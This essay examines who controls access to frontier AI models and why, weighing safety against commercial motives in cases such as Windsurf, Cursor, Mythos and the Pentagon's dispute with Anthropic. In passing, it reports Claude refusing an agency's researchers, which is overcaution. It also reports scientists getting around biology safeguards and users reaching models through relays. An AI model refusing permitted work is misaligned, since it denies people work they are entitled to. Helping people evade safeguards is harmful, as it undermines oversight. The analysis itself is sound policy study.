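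Someone also has to check the organizations that control access. The DNA consortium had a screening protocol for years before outsiders tested it by placing orders and counting the parcels that arrived, and a private laboratory, not an inspector, discovered the army's mistake. AI companies decide for themselves whom to trust with their least restricted models. Researchers could test them much as Esvelt's group tested DNA suppliers, by applying for OpenAI's Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access with invented credentials, telling the police in advance, and counting how many applications succeed. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

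The FDA changed its position on clozapine partly because doctors could point to patients who were going without it. AI developers rarely publish how much legitimate work their safeguards block, and no registry records the people they refuse. Overly burdensome controls also push honest people into breaking rules. Homeland Security Newswire counts legitimate researchers who dodge transport rules to avoid delays as one of the main biosecurity risks at the border. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that "working scientists" had got around its biology safeguards and regional limits, and it did not claim that they meant harm.

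### Where the comparisons break

DNA suppliers can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and few people have a harmless reason to order smallpox genes. Nobody could write an equivalent list for questions about computer security, because attackers and defenders ask the same things. A supplier also has time to phone a customer before making the DNA, while a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds. The advantage of having a list may shrink, however, as Gammack warns that AI can now design sequences that do not resemble any on the lists.

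Satellite pictures lose much of their value quickly. A photograph of a tank column may be useless a week later, so suspending access for a few days can affect a battle. A working software exploit, however, stays useful until someone fixes the flaw, and a method for growing a virus may stay useful for decades.

The Select Agent Program is a better guide to the top tiers of vetted access than to ordinary hosted models. It approves thousands of people, roughly as many as take part in OpenAI's Daybreak, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The program's checks draw on FBI records that AI companies can't search.

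Restrictions on AI are more likely to work than the history of encryption suggests. One programmer could write the encryption program PGP from published mathematics, and it ran on an ordinary home computer. Only a few companies can afford to build a leading AI model, so a customer who is refused one has far fewer substitutes. The case for restricting encryption was also weaker, because strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it.

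Clozapine mainly endangers the patient who takes it. An informed patient can decide that relief from psychosis is worth a small risk of a fatal infection, and the FDA can reasonably leave that choice to the patient and doctor. If an AI company relaxes its rules and somebody uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who never agreed to the risk.

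## Is structured access a safety practice or a way to protect a business?

AI companies sell the models whose use they restrict, whereas the US agencies that decide who may keep anthrax or dispense clozapine sell neither. Shevlane acknowledged in 2022 that OpenAI had partly commercial reasons for offering GPT-3 as a service, and he expected critics to ask whether a developer with a commercial interest could be trusted to decide who gets which capabilities.

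### Two readings of the same arrangement

According to the safety explanation, developers keep the weights because hosting the model lets them refuse requests, monitor use and withdraw access. These controls work whatever the company's motives, so a filter installed to please shareholders is just as effective at stopping an intruder from writing an exploit.

The business explanation is that developers keep the weights private to earn back the cost of training. A developer that makes $5 above its running costs on every million tokens would have to sell 100 trillion tokens to recover a $500 million training run. If it publishes the weights, another company can host the same model and charge less, because it didn't pay for the training. Keeping the weights private also hides the design from rivals. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) cites economic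 research suggesting that firms may earn the most from a technology by limiting "knowledge spillovers" to others. Customers who build on a hosted model also have to keep paying for it, because they have no copy. A company with these incentives would keep its weights private even if the model were harmless, and citing safety would make the decision look better.

Structured access can be both a safety practice and a way to protect a business. A carmaker profits when regulators ban cheap copies of its brake pads, but the copies may still be dangerous. Whether a restriction is useful is therefore a separate question from why a company wanted it.

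A company's motive still matters because it helps predict what the company will do when safety and profit conflict. But withholding the weights is weak evidence of motive, since a cautious company and a purely commercial one would both do it. Only behaviour that is more likely from one than from the other helps tell them apart. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be cautious or purely commercial, and that a cautious company would take some costly step 60% of the time and a purely commercial one 20% of the time. After seeing the company take that step, they should be 75% confident that it is cautious.

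### Five tests

The same company can impose one restriction for safety and another for profit, so it makes sense to test restrictions one at a time.

| Question | What a cautious developer would do | What a purely commercial developer would do | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the restriction track measured danger? | Tighten or loosen it as test results change | Keep it whatever the tests find | The developer often runs the tests |
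| Does the developer give up revenue? | Accept a loss with no obvious return | Accept a loss only to earn more later | A company short of chips may lose little by turning customers away |
| Do the terms bar competitors as well as misuse? | Admit rivals that take care | Bar rivals however careful they are | A rival may copy the model without its safeguards |
| Can outsiders check the stated risk? | Let them test the model | Ask people to trust it | Some details would help attackers |
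| Does the restriction end when the danger passes? | Lift it then | Lift it when the rivalry ends or somebody pays | Danger and rivalry can end together |

### Terms against building competitors

Anthropic forbids business customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. The clause is nearly the same in the March 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) and in a copy of Anthropic's terms from January 2026, although Claude became much better at dangerous tasks between those dates. By contrast, Anthropic changed its rules on security work several times in 2026 alone.

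If the clause is meant to prevent harm, it also covers the wrong people. A start-up would break it by training a customer-service model on Claude's answers, even if that model's refusals were stricter than Claude's. Using Claude to write phishing emails would break Anthropic's separate usage policy but not this clause. The 2024 version let Anthropic approve exceptions, so the company could choose which competitors to tolerate.

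The best safety argument for it is that a model distilled from Claude doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. That would justify banning customers from training powerful models without adequate safeguards, but not banning rival products, many of which involve no training.

Clauses like this are normal in the industry. OpenAI has pointed out that its terms resemble those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Such clauses mainly protect the developer's business and occasionally improve safety, so developers should not count them as safeguards.

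### Windsurf and OpenAI, 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had to stop offering the Claude 3.x models directly to free and trial users. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), those users could still reach the models inside Windsurf with their own API key. Using a different key would not have reduced any danger the models posed in a code editor.

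Anthropic did not cite safety as its reason for limiting Windsurf's access to Claude. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, though Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

Anthropic therefore gave up revenue here for commercial reasons, because losing one customer's fees was better for it than supplying a rival. So lost revenue is good evidence of caution only when the company gets nothing else in return.

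OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's executives, and another software company, Cognition, bought the rest. Cognition announced in July that Windsurf, which OpenAI was no longer buying, again had full access to the latest Claude models.

The episode also weakens the strongest claims about dependence. Windsurf quickly offered its users Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three quarters of the usual price. Losing Claude hurt because many programmers preferred it, but a company that already offers several models can replace one fairly quickly.

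On 1 August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's engineers had broken the clause against competitors by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry and helped to improve safety. It had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's models.

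Some of this testing was useful for safety, so a complete ban would have done some harm. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. In *Claude API Controversy*, Crouse (2025) took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not made that clear. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models before the cut-off. Anthropic was enforcing a commercial rule against a competitor, but the exemption suggests it saw where the rule conflicted with safety.

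### OpenAI and Cursor, 2026

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of the code editor Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explains that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor after a change of owner. It added that Astra, its next model, made it more accountable for how customers behaved.

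This was partly a safety argument, and a reasonable one. A reseller with many customers has to enforce the developer's rules, and a developer has little reason to trust a partner that has broken them before. But OpenAI's announcement describes broken contracts and mentions no harmful use of its models by any of Musk's companies. The terms of service protect OpenAI's business as well as the public.

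OpenAI's handling of the cut-off did not suggest an urgent danger. It gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed, and during that time it left its existing models running and withheld only future ones, including Astra. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. This would have had some safety value, because OpenAI could have monitored and banned each developer directly, without relying on SpaceX. It would also have made Cursor less convenient than Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had turned access to its models into a way to compete.

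Cursor had little legal protection against losing a supplier. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the European Union's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whom a provider drops. The damage would have been limited, since Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic.

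OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI attributed the agreement to technical progress by the two companies and stronger protections on how people may use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

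OpenAI had said it couldn't trust SpaceX. Three months later SpaceX had the same owner and the same history, but the contract had changed. If the new protections let OpenAI check what SpaceX does, the threat to leave improved safety. If they mostly stop SpaceX from training Grok on OpenAI's answers, they protect OpenAI's business. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* says that almost nothing is known about the protections. It also relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted to raise its revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

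The decision looks mainly like commercial bargaining between two companies with good reasons to distrust each other. Publishing the protections would be the easiest way for OpenAI to show that safety was a factor in the decision.

### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by entities in China or other unsupported regions, which probably cost it more than any of these cut-offs. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Dario Amodei later put it at several hundred million. Outsiders can't check either figure. Anthropic said that September that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6% of that.

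Anthropic did benefit from the rule, which made it harder for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which develop their own models, to learn from Claude. The rule also fitted Anthropic's campaign for stricter American policy towards China. But a purely commercial rule would have excluded only AI developers. This one also bars companies that would have paid for Claude without competing with it, such as a Chinese-owned shipping firm or game studio in Singapore.

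The rule is poorly matched to measured danger because it depends on who owns a company, regardless of what the company does with Claude. Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's stated reason, because China's intelligence law is public and does require organisations to cooperate, but it is much harder to establish how often the Chinese state uses that power on foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic has also not said what would lead it to lift the rule.

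Concern about national security explains the rule's breadth and cost better than a wish to weaken Chinese rivals does, though Anthropic welcomed that effect too. The rule may not work, since many of the people it excludes can buy access through a relay.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The argument about motive was fiercest over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic said it would not release models of this class to the public until it had adequate safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. Critics offered two other explanations for the restriction.

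One was marketing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" on a podcast that month and compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people shelters. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity, and the companies given access have a reason to stay on good terms with its maker.

The other was a shortage of computing power. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reports that Anthropic had struggled with capacity for months. A draft announcement that leaked before the launch also described Mythos as very expensive to run. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to everyone anyway, it gave up nothing by calling the restriction a safety measure.

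The $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered its partners covers a small amount of computing. Anthropic listed the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the credits bought between 0.8 and 4 trillion tokens. PayPal's staff use that many, across all their models, in four to twenty days. A company short of chips could provide these credits more easily than it could open the model to the public.

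The timing of the wider release doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic partly solved its capacity and safety problems within a few weeks of each other. In May it secured a large new cluster of chips and doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for most paying plans. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards.

A shortage of chips may have influenced the delay between April and June, but it doesn't account for the restrictions that remain. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a request should cost Anthropic about the same to answer on either. A shortage could explain why Anthropic limited how much customers used the model, but not why it blocked exploit-writing for some customers and allowed it for others.

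Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive, because good marketing and real danger would look similar from outside. The test results are some evidence that the danger was real. AISI, which sells no models, saw a jump in security skills with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's own comparisons showed the largest advantage in writing exploits. The critics had a better case on finding flaws, since older public models could find many of the same ones. Anthropic's later changes follow this difference fairly closely. Fable 5.1 lets the public look for flaws but not write exploits, and a company using danger purely as advertising would have had no reason to make that distinction.

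Anthropic also included Google among the programme's first partners, although Google's Gemini competes with Claude. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so its inclusion is weaker evidence against a commercial motive than it would otherwise be. OpenAI was not among the named partners.

Altman's criticism was awkward for OpenAI, which had been running its own vetted programme since February. In the week Anthropic announced Glasswing, Axios reported that OpenAI was also preparing a model for a small group of companies. By the end of April, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, and in September it gave Astra's strongest security skills first to a group that it mostly declined to name. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's staff became worried about similar capabilities once they had them. OpenAI could instead have been copying a successful advertisement, but withholding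 most of the names would have made for poor publicity.

The evidence supports a safety reason for restricting exploit-writing. Anthropic surely did not mind the publicity, and a chip shortage probably made the decision easier in April. The reason for withholding help with finding flaws was weaker, and Anthropic has since mostly dropped that restriction.

### Companies that sell models and publish them too

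Advocates of open weights argue that the companies warning about published models also sell the alternative, and that outsiders cannot verify the warnings when the weights are private. Research depends heavily on published models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic laboratories produced around 65% of the largest machine-learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the first years of the 2020s. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it or its relatives at a leading AI conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

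Companies that publish their models also have commercial motives. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for a company to give its work away. Outsiders test and improve it for free, new recruits already know how to use it, and rivals' customers may adopt it as a standard. The company can then sell related products. Commercial motives therefore don't count against hosting any more than they count against publishing.

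Several companies sell access to some models and publish the weights of others. Google sells Gemini and publishes the smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 while selling GPT-5. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as it could in biology and computer security, and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. A cautious developer would run a serious test like this. But a developer that only wanted to protect its sales would also have published a model well behind its best one, so the choice of model is consistent with either motive.

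Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3, its strongest model, and published the weights eleven days later. So a company can earn money from hosting without keeping its weights private, although other hosts can then undercut it. This example doesn't support the argument that openness is safe, because K3's safeguards were very weak.

Old models are the clearest test of whether a company restricts access for safety or for business, because the danger from them has largely passed. In 2020 OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as one reason for not publishing GPT-3. Anyone can now download far stronger models, yet OpenAI has never published GPT-3's weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired Claude models but has not offered them to the public. xAI did publish Grok 2.5 in 2025, after replacing it with a newer model.

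OpenAI still keeps GPT-3's weights private, although its original reason, fear of misuse, no longer applies. Lost sales hardly explain the restriction either, since few people would pay for GPT-3 today. OpenAI may want to avoid revealing how it trained its models, or exposing private or copyrighted text that a determined researcher could extract from the weights. Or it may simply not think publishing them is worth the work.

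## Who should set the terms of access?

A developer's motives would matter less if someone else could overrule its decisions. Anthropic decided how long Marta's firm had to wait before it could apply for Mythos, and OpenAI decides which accounts count as higher risk. A customer who disagrees with either decision can complain to the company that made it or go without access.

Shevlane says the obvious criticism of structured access is that it centralises power in developers' hands. Part of the concern is distrust of their motives, but even developers with perfect motives would not have to account to anyone for their choices.

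### Shevlane's four replies

Shevlane replies that developers need not write the rules. Governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and the shops check customers' ages. In the same way, a government could set standards for which capabilities a developer may offer, in what form and to whom, or independent civil society bodies could set them. Hosting makes this easier, because the developer can apply new rules to a model that people already use.

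The alcohol rule works because it is public, applies equally to every shop and can be enforced by checking a card. A rule about help with computer security has to separate people by purpose, so lawmakers would have to leave much of the judgement to the company. Government rules would also move power to the state without spreading it more widely. A government that can bind a developer can reach all of its customers at once, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The case for government rules therefore depends on how the government makes them.

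Shevlane also questions whether open release spreads power at all. He borrows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between the freedom to do something and power over what others may do. Suppose a thousand people in a town download an image generator. Each is free to use it, but none can stop a neighbour from making fake nude pictures of a classmate. If a company hosted the generator and the town had a say in the company's rules, the town could stop the neighbour.

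This is right, but Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunities, which protect a person from somebody else's power. Someone who has downloaded a model has something like an immunity, because no company or government can easily switch the model off. Windsurf's customers had no such protection when Anthropic cut their access. Open release spreads less power than its supporters claim, but it does free people from the power that providers have over every user of a hosted model.

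His third reply is that wide availability may favour people who are already powerful. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would gain most, because the law lets them make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. But this depends on the tool. Encryption protects anyone who uses it, often against the state. Help with finding software flaws falls in between, since a lone programmer can use it but a bank with a security department can use it better. Vetted access also favours the powerful. For example, Anthropic's first named partners for Mythos included Google and JPMorganChase.

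Finally, Shevlane points out that "democratisation" can mean that many people use a technology, or that people decide together how it is built and used. Publishing a model widens its use but undermines collective decisions, because nobody can enforce them on downloaded copies. Structured access makes collective control possible, but hosted models have so far spread widely without it. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users have no vote on how it is run, and their main influence is to complain or leave, as they did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

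### Developers: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Shevlane suggested that developers could use structured access against the powerful, for example by refusing access to governments that want AI for political repression. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how its own government could use its models.

The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, when talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and he signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of the work its contractors do for it, so Anthropic stood to lose business from contractors as well as from the Pentagon.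 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

Hegseth issued a designation under each of two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found that the designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

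The courts reached different results, but the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It held that the law before it did not require a bad motive, a reading the dissenting judge rejected, so it asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

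Some of this evidence is weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its models, and nearly every developer of a hosted model can update it, so this reasoning, read broadly, could apply to any of them.

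On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan retelling of the interview. He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are wider limits than the two in the original dispute.

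The Pentagon's best argument is about legitimacy. If a supplier can veto a lawful operation, it decides a public question through a private contract, and voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president whose wars they dislike. The Pentagon's worry about reliability is also reasonable. Any customer of a hosted model depends on a company that might refuse, and a French bank worried about Washington has a similar complaint.

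But a company that declines to sell something for a particular purpose isn't governing anybody, as long as the customer can buy it elsewhere. Anthropic also had a reason not to accept "lawful" as the limit, since lawmakers have barely started to address autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could have ended its contract and chosen another supplier, but it also penalized the company for refusing by designating it a supply-chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The officials MeriTalk names include senior members of Democratic administrations, who may have political reasons to object, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

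The limits had a mixed effect. Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", but Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. It seems a developer can refuse a government but may face serious consequences and may not be able to enforce the refusal immediately.

### Governments: GPT-5.6 Sol's approved customers

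On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

The first large test came before officials had worked out the details. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, only a small group of partners would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* says there were roughly 20 partners and that the administration approved them. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral says only that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities, which is much less intrusive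 than submitting them for approval. Sam Altman's reaction suggests that officials had some say in the choice. He said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

OpenAI had already judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold. It accepted the limit two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the decision may not have been entirely voluntary. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and warned that, if it became a lasting practice, it would keep useful tools from developers, security professionals and partners abroad. The company also stood to lose sales under the limit. The delay was short, and by August OpenAI was offering Sol with ordinary public safeguards.

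Altman is right to distinguish testing a model from picking its customers. Officials may know things about foreign attackers that no company knows, which helps them judge what a model could do in the wrong hands. But if they choose 20 customers, they also decide which businesses get a head start on their competitors. A published rule, such as one admitting every hospital with a security team, would carry less risk of favouritism than an unpublished list. The same concern about favouritism applies to OpenAI's own list of Astra testers, which is largely unpublished.

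### What process exists now

The White House completed its review framework in early August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Reporters have learned some of its contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day officials presented the framework to companies, reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither criterion clearly. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials conduct the review, and no single office is in charge.

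Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that officials did not let company representatives scan or photograph the document, so participants relied largely on memory. The document contains no process for public reporting of incidents.

Open models are excluded, which is convenient for their developers but a strange choice for safety, because a review before release is most useful when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. A reviewer with time for only one of two equally capable models should probably choose the open one.

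Officials use a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's security skills are strong enough for review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that publishing the benchmark could help attackers, but adds that outsiders can't assess whether officials apply the rules consistently when the whole process is secret. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the definitions, the deadlines and the name of the person who decides, as examination boards do. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

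The review is hard to challenge because it is both secret and voluntary. The Next Web calls it a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or contest. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because Hegseth had signed a determination under specific laws. OpenAI agreed to a request, so it had no order to appeal. The customers who had to wait for Sol had even less to challenge, since nobody had formally refused them anything.

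The other arrangements are looser. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls on their models, staff to verify those controls, outside auditors and a committee of independent directors. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

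These four commitments concern how models behave, not who may use them or what someone can do after a refusal. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, and could address both questions.

### Independent bodies

Shevlane proposed a shared hosting platform for laboratories that can't afford their own service, and it could also help with the centralisation objection. Its experts would make standardised decisions about who gets which capabilities, and it would monitor whether developers and users kept to the terms. A refused applicant would at least face the same rules for every model on the platform.

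The leading companies have little reason to join a shared platform. They would have to trust another organisation with the weights their business depends on, and a platform holding every company's weights would be a very attractive target for thieves. A body could instead write the rules and hear complaints while each developer kept hosting its own models. This would give up uniform enforcement but avoid both problems.

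Toh and Jain would put regulators in charge of three tiers. Models for learning would be open to anyone, with published weights. Models for research and business would require registration and some monitoring, which would tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models. A regulator would rate each model from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would decide the tier:

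*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>consequence</sub>, *T*<sub>usage and safety</sub>)

A chemistry tutor for schools might rate 1 on everything except capability. If tests showed that it could help someone make a nerve agent, it would rate 3 on capability and belong in the top tier, whatever its maker intended. This stops developers from getting a lower tier by describing a powerful model as educational.

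Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a difficult case for this scheme because they are one model with two sets of safeguards. If the regulator tested the model without safeguards, both would be in the top tier and the public would lose Fable. If it tested each product with its safeguards on, Fable might be in a lower tier, but its rating would depend on filters that somebody may get past. The criteria don't settle which to test, but they allow a regulator to move a system up a tier provisionally when somebody shows that its safeguards can be removed, until the developer supplies new evidence. Using that rule in June might have had much the same immediate effect as the government's order, but with a published reason and a known way for the developer to get the decision reversed.

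Toh and Jain compare who could assign the tiers. Developers are fast, but nobody independent verifies their ratings. Legislators have authority, but they are slow and their thresholds are crude, such as the EU's, which is based on the amount of computing used in training. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes. However, their mathematics includes a maximum tolerable risk that the regulating body sets, and testing can't determine that number. Setting it means deciding how many researchers it is worth refusing to prevent one attack, which is a political choice even for an expert body.

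Outside evaluators also depend on developers for their own access. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are supposed to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send requests to the model, including versions without safety training, and see its reasoning. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word. At the highest, they can also inspect and alter its internal activity, which no outside evaluator had yet done with a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026. According to the paper, companies could already provide the middle level.

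Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, a quarter of that time. In a week, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, and they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A 30-day government review includes about 20 business days, so independent evaluators could work alongside officials without delaying a release further.

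A shortage of expertise is harder to fix. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, of which industry laboratories produced 16 on their own and universities produced one. Most people who know how to build such models therefore work for the companies an independent body would oversee. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend publicly funded computing for academics and programmes that let outsiders study companies' models on controlled terms.

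### How the three deciders compare

| | Developers | Governments | Independent bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | They built the model, but nobody elected them | Voters choose them in democracies, but only their own citizens vote | Depends on who appoints them |
| Speed | Moments for a request, days for many applications | Hours to withdraw a model, weeks to restore it | About four weeks for a thorough evaluation |
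| Expertise | Best knowledge of the model | Secret intelligence about threats | Limited by the access and staff they can get |
| Accountability | Shareholders, customers who can leave, general law | Voters and courts, if the rules are public | Their funders and whoever appoints them |
| Appeal | To the same company | To a court, if there is a formal order | None yet, though they could hear appeals against the others |

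Only developers can judge individual requests in the seconds available. Governments are better placed to set outer limits that bind every company, because without them a cautious developer loses customers to a careless one. Independent bodies are too slow for either job in an emergency, but they could test developers' claims in advance and review their decisions afterwards.

Appeals are probably the easiest improvement to make. Suppose Anthropic rejected Marta's application for Defense Access because it couldn't verify her firm. A small outside panel could check her documents against the published criteria and tell Anthropic to reconsider, without seeing the model. The panel would need to be careful about how it explained its decisions, because the explanations could teach dishonest applicants how to pass. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer a review by anyone outside the company.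 Anthropic's new shareholders, who could first buy its stock on the Nasdaq in November, have no obvious reason to ask for one.

### Users in countries without a frontier developer

If Marta's firm were in Nairobi, Anthropic, an American company, would decide whether she could use Mythos, and the US Commerce Department could overrule it. She would have no vote in either decision. Kenya's government could regulate how people use AI in Kenya, but it couldn't make Anthropic serve them. Shevlane's second meaning of democratisation assumes a community that can decide together, but most of the world's users live under governments that have no power over the developer.

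America's allies are only slightly better placed. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that governments outside the process would have to guess how Washington vets models that their own hospitals and banks use. The European Union has more influence because developers want to sell there, so it can ask American companies to admit outside evaluators. Countries with small markets could set common conditions together, and developers might comply to keep those customers, as foreign DNA suppliers follow American rules to keep American customers.

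Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body for access, modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computer networks connect. But developers would have less reason to comply than networks do, because a network that ignores the technical rules can't exchange data with the others, while a developer that ignores access rules may gain the customers other developers refuse. Toh and Jain acknowledge that some developers will publish their weights regardless and that regulators would have to coordinate across borders.

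Until they do, the Nairobi firm's best protection is a weaker model that it or a local company can run. A hospital that preferred a hosted model could keep a locally run one as a backup.
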